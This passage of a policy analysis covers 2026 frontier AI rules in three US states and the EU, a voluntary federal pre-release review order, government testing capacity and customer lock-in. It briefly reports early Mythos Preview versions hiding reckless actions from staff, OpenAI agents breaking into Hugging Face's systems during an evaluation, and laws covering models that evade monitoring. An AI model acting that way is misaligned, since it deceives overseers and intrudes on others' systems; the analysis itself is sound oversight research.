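New York adds one duty that can start before anyone outside the company has access. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement's listed contents are the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts, with nothing about what the model can do. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's annual revenue.

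Illinois adopted SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it was the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, extends the exception to "deploy" to also cover access for "researching" the frontier model. This would help a sociologist who studies how people respond to a model, because her work may not count as evaluating it. The biologist designing proteins still falls outside the exception because she is researching proteins rather than the model.

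The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must file a disclosure statement from then on, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

The section on transparency reports gives no start date. Read literally, it applies from 2027, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) says these reports also start in 2028. One argument for the later date is that large developers must summarise in them assessments made under their framework, which Illinois doesn't require until 2028. The date makes little difference to a developer that also operates in California, because it already has to publish almost the same report there.

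The auditor checks once a year whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, and can see material the developer redacted for the public. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audits do check whether developers follow their own frameworks, but they come too late to affect most previews. A six-week preview could begin and end between two audits, and the auditor cannot delay a release.

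### When a model reaches the EU market

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses three related terms. *Making available* means supplying an AI system or general-purpose model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. *Placing on the market* means making the system or model available there for the first time. *Putting into service* means supplying a system for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. This last term applies to AI systems, such as a program for screening job applicants, but not to a model on its own.

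These definitions don't depend on the number of customers or on whether the developer calls the release a preview. On a plain reading, a developer that supplies a model to a single paying partner in Paris has placed it on the market. A free trial can count too if it is part of the developer's business.

The Act excludes systems and models made and used solely for scientific research and development. A commercial model doesn't qualify just because one laboratory has it under a research licence. A separate exclusion covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, including ordinary laboratory testing, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer would therefore struggle to use it for a paid preview in which partners run the model on live systems.

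Giving a model to unpaid research testers may or may not count as placing it on the market. A developer could argue that it is still testing the model. A regulator could reply that free supply also counts when it is part of a commercial activity. The developer's argument is weaker if the testers also use the model for their own work instead of only examining it.

The Act has special rules for testing high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. Under the text adopted in 2024, a developer who wants to test such a system in real conditions must submit a plan to a national authority for approval. The test can normally last up to six months and may be extended by another six, and participants generally have to consent.

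A developer can also join a regulatory sandbox, a limited release run as a trial, which an authority supervises from the start under an agreed plan. The authority can suspend the trial if the participants cannot reduce a serious risk. Developers who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines, though they remain liable for any damage. But lawmakers designed these procedures for AI systems, not for releasing general-purpose models such as Mythos Preview, and developers of such models don't have to use them.

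Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Notification can therefore be due during training, long before anyone outside the developer uses the model.

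A foreign developer that places a model on the EU market must appoint a representative there. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that this does little to control open-weight models, because people can copy the files without involving the representative. A hosted preview is easier to supervise, since one company controls access. CEPS also wants the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, to be able to test them for offensive cyber capabilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports.

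### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the duties for general-purpose models. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess serious risks before placing a model on the market, and to go ahead only if they judge those risks acceptable. They must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time they place it on the market, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release.

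The Code treats staged access as one possible safety measure. GGI, a legal network, sees Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos as an example of the risk reduction the Code encourages. So in the EU, a limited release may both trigger a developer's duties and help fulfil them.

### Whether Mythos Preview reached the EU market

In April 2026, Anthropic talked to the European Commission about its models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that because Anthropic had signed the Code, it had to deal with risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". On this view, the Code's commitments apply whether or not Mythos Preview had reached the market, so Regnier didn't have to decide whether it had.

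The Commission had little power over Anthropic at the time. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but that the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Mythos Preview had been in use for almost four months by then. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began.

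By May, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times but had not used its power to designate models as posing systemic risk, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Later that month, officials planned to ask Anthropic to make Mythos available to the EU, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The planned request suggests that they didn't think Anthropic had already done so. These statements don't formally settle whether Mythos Preview has been placed on the EU market.

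Arguably, Anthropic's model had reached the EU market anyway. Several launch partners were multinational companies, and if their staff in Europe used the model, Anthropic may have supplied it for use there. The opposing view is that a contract between two American companies is an American transaction wherever their employees work. The June expansion to other countries strengthens the first argument. If one of the new participants was a European company working on its own software, the model would be on the EU market under a plain reading of the Act.

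A developer can therefore postpone the EU's market duties by leaving Europe out of the first release. European authorities then have less legal power over the model and less chance to learn about it. European companies also cannot become dependent on a model they don't have, so the concerns about limited release that follow from dependence don't apply there. But Europe would still face some of the danger, since someone with access elsewhere could use the model to attack European systems.

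### How the laws treat internal use

The three states regulate internal use more directly than the EU does. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a sufficiently large model, before it has anything to release. If it is a large developer, its framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally".

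Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York and Illinois the state agency must agree to it. All three states keep the summaries out of public records, so regulators can learn about a secret model without the public finding out.

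These rules qualify Kwon and Casper's finding that legal duties apply mainly to external release. But a quarterly summary can arrive late. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, and that whole period could have fallen between two summaries.

Developers must report safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes seemed to hide reckless actions from Anthropic's staff. The developer is the first to judge whether such behaviour increased the risk enough to require a report.

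EU law is less definite. One of the AI Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, exempts a developer's own model from the Act's duties for models when the developer uses it purely for internal processes. Those processes must not be essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A model that only helps the accounts department would probably be exempt. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products is harder to classify, because customers never use it directly but the company may not be able to deliver the products without it.

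### When the duties apply

The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems but left the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models unchanged. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The main dates are now:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
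| August 2, 2025 | EU duties for new general-purpose models |
| January 1, 2026 | California's SB 53 |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act, and disclosure statements in Illinois |
| December 2, 2027 | EU duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring |
| January 1, 2028 | Frameworks and audits in Illinois |
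| August 2, 2028 | EU duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as machinery |

### One model at four stages

Suppose a large developer trains a model above the American threshold and has staff and users in all three states. It first uses the model internally, then gives it to unpaid research testers, then to fifty paying partners and finally to everyone. The table shows the developer's duties once every Illinois provision applies. Duties from the internal stage continue through the later stages.

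| Stage | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Framework, summaries of internal risk, incident reports | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | Notice to the Commission; other duties probably not, unless the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights |
| Unpaid research testers | No transparency report if they mainly evaluate the model | As in California | As in California; research on the model is also exempt | Probably no market duties if they only test the model; unclear if they also use it for their own work |
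| Fifty paying partners | Transparency report by the first day of access, unless evaluation is the main purpose | As in California | As in California | Market duties from the first supply in the EU |
| General availability | New report only if the model is new or substantially modified | As in California | As in California | Existing duties continue, or begin now if the EU was left out before |

A developer's legal duties change most when it extends access from testers to paying partners. General availability gives far more people access to the model but adds few duties, or none if the release to partners has already triggered them. A developer that wanted to delay the transparency report would therefore gain more by describing its partners as evaluators than by postponing general availability.

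### Who can stop a release

The three states require developers only to publish, file or report information, or to undergo an audit. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks these duties for a penalty, but the laws don't let an official delay a release because a report is unconvincing. New York and California can also punish a large developer for breaking its own framework, and an earlier version of the Illinois bill had the same rule.

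A developer that commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk faces a penalty if it does. This is the closest these state laws come to formal review, but the developer sets the threshold, carries out the assessment and can rewrite the framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The federal executive order of June 2026 is separate from these laws.

The EU has stronger powers. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside body before they can go on sale, and authorities can reject plans to test high-risk systems in real conditions. For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But these last measures apply to models already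 on the market, whose first users may have started to build them into their work.

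## United States government review before release in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US federal government came closer to controlling the release of frontier models than the states or the European Union had, and it did so without a new law. On June 2, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give officials any new model with dangerous hacking capabilities before sharing it with outside partners, and to choose those partners with the government's help. Later that month, OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6 needed government clearance.

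### What the order asks of developers

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Accounts differ on how much the text then changed. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, describes the June version as scaled back, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the earlier draft nearly identical.

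Under the final text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for this decision while its model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government early access and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" that get access next.

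Developers don't have to do any of this. The order expressly gives officials no authority to require a licence or permit for new models. It also covers only the danger from hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify under its test.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA is a sensible choice for judging cyberattacks because it knows a lot about them. But the threshold is classified, so rival developers and the public can't check whether officials apply it consistently.

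### When the 30 days run

The order's best-known provision is a period of up to 30 days in which the government can examine a model, but press reports disagree about when it falls. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* places it before "a full public release", Fortune (2026) before models "launch", and Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, before "broader release". All three descriptions suggest that partners could already be using the model during the review.

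Under the order, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The period therefore ends when the first partners outside the government get the model, which may be long before the public does. The word "other" fits this reading because it makes the government the first trusted partner. The law firms Ropes & Gray, Pillsbury and Fenwick read the provision the same way. The official White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves out the 30 days, which probably made the provision harder to report accurately.

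If a developer planned to give a model to partners on September 1 and to everyone on October 1, the government could, under the order, have the model from August 2 and finish its tests before any partner started work. If the period were counted back from public release instead, the government would get the model on September 1, the same day as the partners. The partners would then have had a month to connect the model to their own systems by the time officials reached a conclusion.

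The order therefore puts review before limited release, which weakens the concern that outsiders will use a system before the government reviews it. However, this applies only to developers that take part, and the review period is "up to" 30 days, so a developer could give the government two days and still comply. Nothing requires officials to reach a conclusion before partners get access.

A full 30 days could also be hard to fit into a developer's schedule. Many Glasswing partners started using Mythos Preview only a few weeks after Anthropic's own staff did. If the order had existed then and Anthropic had offered the full period, it would probably have had to make those partners wait.

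### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 arrived before the government had worked out how its reviews would run. The company spent a month previewing the model for officials, including in meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House in early June. The White House's cyber and science offices then asked the company to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

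A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure that the safeguards were adequate. On June 24, two days before the preview, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. His concern suggests that a month of previews had not been an orderly review, since he was still checking who had tested the model and who had only seen what it could do in a meeting.

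The preview opened on June 26 with about 20 companies. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but Axios reported that it had not expected the government to approve each customer. Accounts conflict on whether the government approved the partners or only received their names. Roytburg and Nolan largely reconcile them by reporting that OpenAI submitted names, the government gave feedback, and customers needed clearance before they could use the model. In practice this was government approval, although OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary.

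OpenAI complied but publicly objected to this becoming the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company had a commercial interest in making that argument. It said it cooperated because it considered this the best path to a broad release within weeks.

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman had told staff he hoped for a public release a "couple of weeks" later, and OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before launch. The government had supported that plan unless the extra testing raised concerns. The release could have stayed on schedule because the tests found nothing serious or because nobody looked closely, so the dates alone are little evidence of how useful the review was.

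This was close to a formal review, because a public body examined the models, delayed their general release and set conditions on who could use them first. But officials relied on a request rather than a legal power. The request was hard to refuse, since the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 earlier that month. Wilson Sonsini points out that the order's ban on mandatory licensing doesn't mention export controls, and that a covered frontier model is a strong candidate for them. So a developer that declined the voluntary review could still face binding export controls.

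### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to turn these steps into a working procedure. The White House said it had met the deadline, but it would not reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, the White House presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

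Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. This may be broader than the order's test, since "national security" could include biological weapons. Various officials conduct the review rather than a single office. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. It isn't clear whether these are the government's employees or the developer's. If they are the developer's, the review would also restrict internal use, which the order itself does not restrict.

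Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. This makes the results more relevant, because testers can examine the safeguards that customers will encounter. But it leaves less time to repair a serious fault, and a developer with a launch date and signed customers has more reason to argue that the fault is minor.

The framework excludes open-weight models, even though review before release matters most for these, since their developers can't withdraw them afterwards. One defence of the exclusion is that the US government can't make Chinese developers take part, so a rule for open models would burden only American developers. That is a fair point about competition, but it doesn't address the problem that open-weight models can't be withdrawn.

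Companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, some were working from memory a month later and still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review their models or which models were covered. One source summarised the definition of covered models as the government telling the industry "you know what I mean". Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies that weren't invited could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in to rules they had not seen. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

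The tests are classified, and the government has some reason to keep the questions secret, because a developer that knew them in detail could train its model to score below the threshold. That doesn't explain why the government would also hide the deadlines, the names of the reviewing offices or how a company applies.

The framework also has no process for telling the public about real-world incidents that models cause before release. In July, OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The order's 30-day period would not necessarily have covered such an incident, because a developer can run agents internally for months before offering the government a model.

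### Who chooses the first customers

In July, news reports described the administration as deciding who got access to new models, while the White House denied that it approved releases. Both can be accurate, because officials can clear a list of customers and leave the date of public release to the developer. For GPT-5.6, there was little difference between choosing users and approving the release, because only the customers on the list had access until July 9.

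Supporters of the review mainly argue that a short period with selected users gives officials time to look for threats and, as with Project Glasswing, gives defenders a head start on repairs. BGR Group considers the voluntary period a workable starting point, though some may dispute its length. The White House presents the order as a partnership with industry that avoids "top-down" regulation.

Critics object mainly to how the government picks customers, and less to testing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". The government has published no criteria for choosing partners, and companies it leaves out have nowhere to appeal. They also couldn't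 sue under the order, because it creates no rights enforceable in court.

Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that the undefined criteria could also affect competition among customers. A software company that got GPT-5.6 13 days after a rival received it on June 26 was hardly affected. The delay would matter more if a model were limited to trusted partners for six months.

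The danger of favouritism also depends on the government's relationship with the companies it reviews. In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". Without published criteria, Anthropic would have trouble telling whether a decision was made for security reasons or as punishment, although an agency that dislikes a company can still test its model fairly.

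The critics have the stronger argument about selection, but their objections don't count against early testing. The order treats the two as separate options, so a developer could give the government 30 days with a model and then choose its own partners. Officials may have good reasons to keep a particular company off the list, such as poor security or foreign ownership. They could publish these reasons as general rules without revealing anything about the model.

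### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also directed the Treasury Secretary to work with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by July 2. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first, and coordinate the distribution of patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

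The clearinghouse could make a limited release more useful, though it doesn't review models or decide who gets them. Volunteer maintainers could not keep up with the reports from Project Glasswing, some of which were duplicates. The clearinghouse could stop several companies from scanning the same library and sending duplicate reports, and it could tell maintainers which reports to read first.

It is less clear who would fix the flaws. The order directs budget officials to look for grants that could help develop AI tools for detecting flaws, but Glasswing mainly lacked people to check and fix them. If the clearinghouse mostly adds to the number of confirmed flaws, a longer head start for defenders would achieve little.

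The order also encourages wider use by directing CISA to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which have much to gain from such a model because they rarely have large security teams. But if officials later found a serious fault in the model, they would have to withdraw it from hospitals that had started using it at the government's suggestion.

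### Who does the testing

A small centre in the Commerce Department has more experience testing unreleased models than any other civilian body. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

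In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. It announced then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and staff from other agencies can take part. The government therefore had a working system of early access before the June order, though the centre, described in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, still had no permanent basis in law.

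According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre has $10 million a year, or $2 million for each of the five developers. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack GPT-5.6 in search of weaknesses. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, testing this one series of models from one company would cost $1.4 million, about a seventh of the centre's annual budget. The centre would struggle to check much of the developers' work when several of them release models in the same month, even though it doesn't have to repeat all of it.

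The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April, the government pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

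The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Its partners still publish some of its work. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, along with results for about 30 models (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). But a general test is a poor substitute for a report on the model that a company is about to release.

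Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions, so the details remain uncertain. Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Others fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Outsiders could test that fear more easily if the centre still published reports, because they could compare them with findings from companies and foreign institutes.

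The government may be able to spend more than $10 million on reviews. The June order gives the main decision to the NSA, a far larger organisation, and in October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The government may have plenty of expertise on cyberattacks. The centre's weakness matters more for subjects outside the intelligence agencies' usual work, such as whether a model misleads its users or takes reckless steps to finish a task. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argues that treating AI safety as a national security matter also overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

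### Early access in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget, but it too depends on developers' consent, since no British law requires developers to submit a model before release. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results.

The British institute has kept publishing its test results, and those for Mythos Preview gave outsiders a measurement that didn't come from Anthropic. The institute tests models early but doesn't choose their customers, which shows that the two roles can be separated.

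The institute's findings don't bind anyone. Anthropic released Fable 5 despite the institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic may have been right, since partial progress isn't a working jailbreak, but it was judging its own product. The arrangement is also voluntary, and a developer can end it, so the institute has some reason to avoid conflict. American officials, by contrast, showed that they could hold back a release, but they have published little that would let anyone judge whether the delay was justified.

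### What a review can establish in 30 days

Thirty days is enough to find out whether a model has certain known abilities. Testers can run it through a set of simulated attacks, compare the results with those of earlier models and repeat the tests with the safeguards removed. They can also try to defeat the safeguards. DualChem's 600 questions would take a model hours at most, and Scale AI keeps them private so that developers can't train their models on the answers. Agencies can also use the model to look for flaws in their own software before outsiders get the same tool.

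Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability more conclusively than it can show that the model lacks one. If testers get a model to break into a realistic copy of a bank's network, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, a more skilled attacker with better software and more time might still succeed. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on the Firefox and Chrome browsers found the beginnings of an attack but not a working one. A month of government testing could have shown that the model was more dangerous than OpenAI thought, but could hardly have proved that nobody would ever complete the attack.

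Rare failures are even harder to detect. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 long tasks. Testers who run 1,000 such tasks have only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. For a 95% chance, they would need to run about 30,000 tasks, or 1,000 a day for a month. Customers who gave the model a million such tasks a day would encounter the failure about 100 times daily.

Computers can run that many tasks, but judging the results takes people or reliable software. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. If an agent has to book a flight, a test that checks only the booking would miss a serious mistake along the way. Someone has to examine every step, and the records for a single long task may run to hundreds of pages.

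Other questions can't be answered until customers have the model. Officials who test it in a sealed facility won't learn how it behaves in customers' systems, or whether a hospital's staff stop checking its work after a few months. Partners would be the first to learn these things, and they start using the model only after the government's 30 days are over. The order doesn't provide for a second review after the partners have used it. The Commerce Department's agreements allow tests after deployment, so officials could examine the model again before general availability, but the developer wouldn't have to wait for the results.

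## How early access becomes dependence

A partner that has used a model for a week can usually give it up easily. After a year, the partner may have built software around the model, changed how its staff work and lost the people or tools that used to do the job. Each of these changes makes the model harder to give up.

### Where switching costs come from

A firm that uses a model for more than conversation has to connect it to databases, code and internal tools, set permissions and test the results. The switching cost is only the work the firm would have to repeat to use a different model. Suppose a bank spends 400 hours fitting a model into its software. If another developer's model works with the same connections and most of the same instructions, the switching cost might be only 40 hours.

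*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) includes fine-tuned models, prompt libraries and software written for one vendor among the things that make switching costly. These may work badly with another vendor's model, and a firm that switches has to test everything again before it can trust the replacement.

A firm can come to rely on a new model without noticing or deciding to, because some systems adopt a vendor's latest model automatically. In June 2026, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms, automated agents and routing rules for links to the two models.

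Staff habits matter more when a firm loses access to all models than when it has to switch models. If a firm reassigns the people who used to review contracts by hand, it can still replace one model with another, but it can't easily go back to manual review. A regulator can therefore disrupt the firm more by restricting every model of a certain capability than by withdrawing a single model.

Security work creates a further kind of dependence because it never finishes. A company that scans its code with Claude Mythos has to scan each new version of the code too, and it has more reason to continue once attackers have similar tools. If it loses access to the model, it keeps the list of flaws already found but may lose help with checking and repairing them. Some of that help is easy to replace, since companies can also repair code with public models such as Claude Opus 4.7.

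Low early prices can speed up this process. Burnat and Davidson cite economic research in which firms first compete for customers with good terms, then raise prices once switching is hard. Anthropic's free credits for Project Glasswing participants fit the first half of that pattern, but Anthropic later lowered its prices instead of raising them.

Limited release could reduce or increase partners' dependence on a model. Partners who know their access is provisional have a reason to keep their old tools, but if nobody else sells a comparable model, they cannot switch to another supplier.

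### Individuals, firms and governments

For an individual, the loss may be personal as well as practical. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of changes to AI companions, found that withdrawal was the most common disruption among the cases it collected. Users also felt a loss when a service stayed open but changed its model. After Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, introduced a new model, users complained that characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities. A rival product can't easily supply the same character, even if it is better at every measurable task.

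Firms depend on models mostly because of the software, skills and contracts they have built around them. They can pay in advance to reduce this dependence, for instance by keeping a second supplier and testing it regularly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) discusses earlier research on online stockbrokers, which found that switching costs varied a lot between companies in the same industry. Switching costs probably vary between AI vendors too, so it would be a mistake to assume one figure for the whole industry.

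Governments are both customers and regulators. An agency that relies on a model for its own defence has a reason to keep the model available, whatever it thinks of the vendor. But it can also exempt itself from a restriction and keep using the model while restricting everyone else.

### Why a dependent customer may check less

Dependence could weaken oversight before any regulator gets involved, because a customer that can't leave a vendor may see less point in checking the vendor's work. Burnat and Davidson make this argument with a mathematical model of one vendor and one customer.

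The vendor moves first. It chooses how easy its system is to audit, *t*, and how much effort to put into reducing harm, *e*. If the system starts with a risk *θ*, the probability of harm is

*q* = *θ* − *e*

and it can't fall below zero. The customer then decides whether to adopt the system and how closely to monitor it, *m*. The probability that usable evidence of harm comes to light rises with both auditability and monitoring:

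*p* = 1 − exp(−*αt* − *βm*)

Here *α* and *β* measure how well each of them produces evidence. If there is evidence, the customer can recover part of its loss, for example by claiming compensation or credibly threatening to leave. That part would be *δ* if switching were free, but the switching cost *s* reduces it to *δ*/(1 + *s*). With *κ* as the size of the customer's loss when harm occurs, its expected loss is

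*κq* × [1 − *p* × *δ*/(1 + *s*)]

The customer increases its monitoring until a little more would cost as much as it is worth. If *c* sets the cost of monitoring, this happens when

*cm* = *κqβ* × *δ*/(1 + *s*) × exp(−*αt* − *βm*)

A higher *s* makes the right-hand side smaller, so the customer monitors less. The vendor foresees this. It makes the system only as auditable as customers or certifiers require, because anything beyond that costs money and exposes it to penalties. Its effort to reduce harm is

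*e* = (*λF*/*k*) × (*H* + *Δ*), where *H* = 1 − exp(−*αt* − *βm*)/(1 + *βm*)

up to the point where no risk remains. In this equation, *λF* is the scale of the penalty, *k* is the cost of reducing harm, and *Δ* is the extra exposure from independent audits that the vendor can't block. *H* is somewhat larger than *p* because a safer product also leads the customer to monitor less, which is a small additional reward for the vendor.

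Burnat and Davidson work through an example with a starting risk of 0.6, a required auditability of 0.2, and every other weight set to 1:

| Case | Switching cost *s* | Independent audit *Δ* | Monitoring *m* | Harm reduction *e* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower switching cost, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
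| Lower switching cost and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0 |

Making switching easier by lowering *s* from 9 to 1 raises the share of recourse the customer keeps from a tenth to half, and lowers expected harm by about 27%. The fall to zero in the last row comes from the audit alone. An audit strength of 0.42 would be enough to eliminate the harm even with *s* at 9, but removing all barriers to switching without an audit would still leave expected harm at about 0.21. In this example, dependence adds to the harm, but weak independent checking is the larger problem.

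The case for limited release relies on partners to find and report faults. If early access does lead to dependence, partners would have less and less reason to look for faults as they built the model into their work, making limited release a weaker source of evidence.

### What the result rests on

The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a customer monitors only to collect evidence it can use against the vendor. Real customers also monitor to catch mistakes before they cause damage. A hospital may check its software's output more carefully because it can't replace the software, and the model leaves out this possibility. Burnat and Davidson also assume the formula *δ*/(1 + *s*) rather than deriving or measuring it. A customer with a strong contract could claim compensation without threatening to leave.

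The model has only one vendor and one round of decisions, so the vendor can't lose future customers by getting a reputation for unsafe products. In a real market, competition for new customers might keep it careful even when existing customers can't easily leave. The model also fixes the switching cost from the start, so it shows what happens to a dependent customer but not how the customer became dependent. The numbers, which Burnat and Davidson call illustrative, don't measure how much harm dependence causes in practice.

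The model does help compare remedies. Independent audits and easier switching have the effects shown in the table. Mandatory incident reporting and liability for harm each add to the vendor's incentive, whether or not the customer monitors. A reporting duty adds to it only to the extent that a regulator receives usable reports and acts on them, so a narrow duty like California's would add little. Liability also requires proof. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, but claimants must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage.

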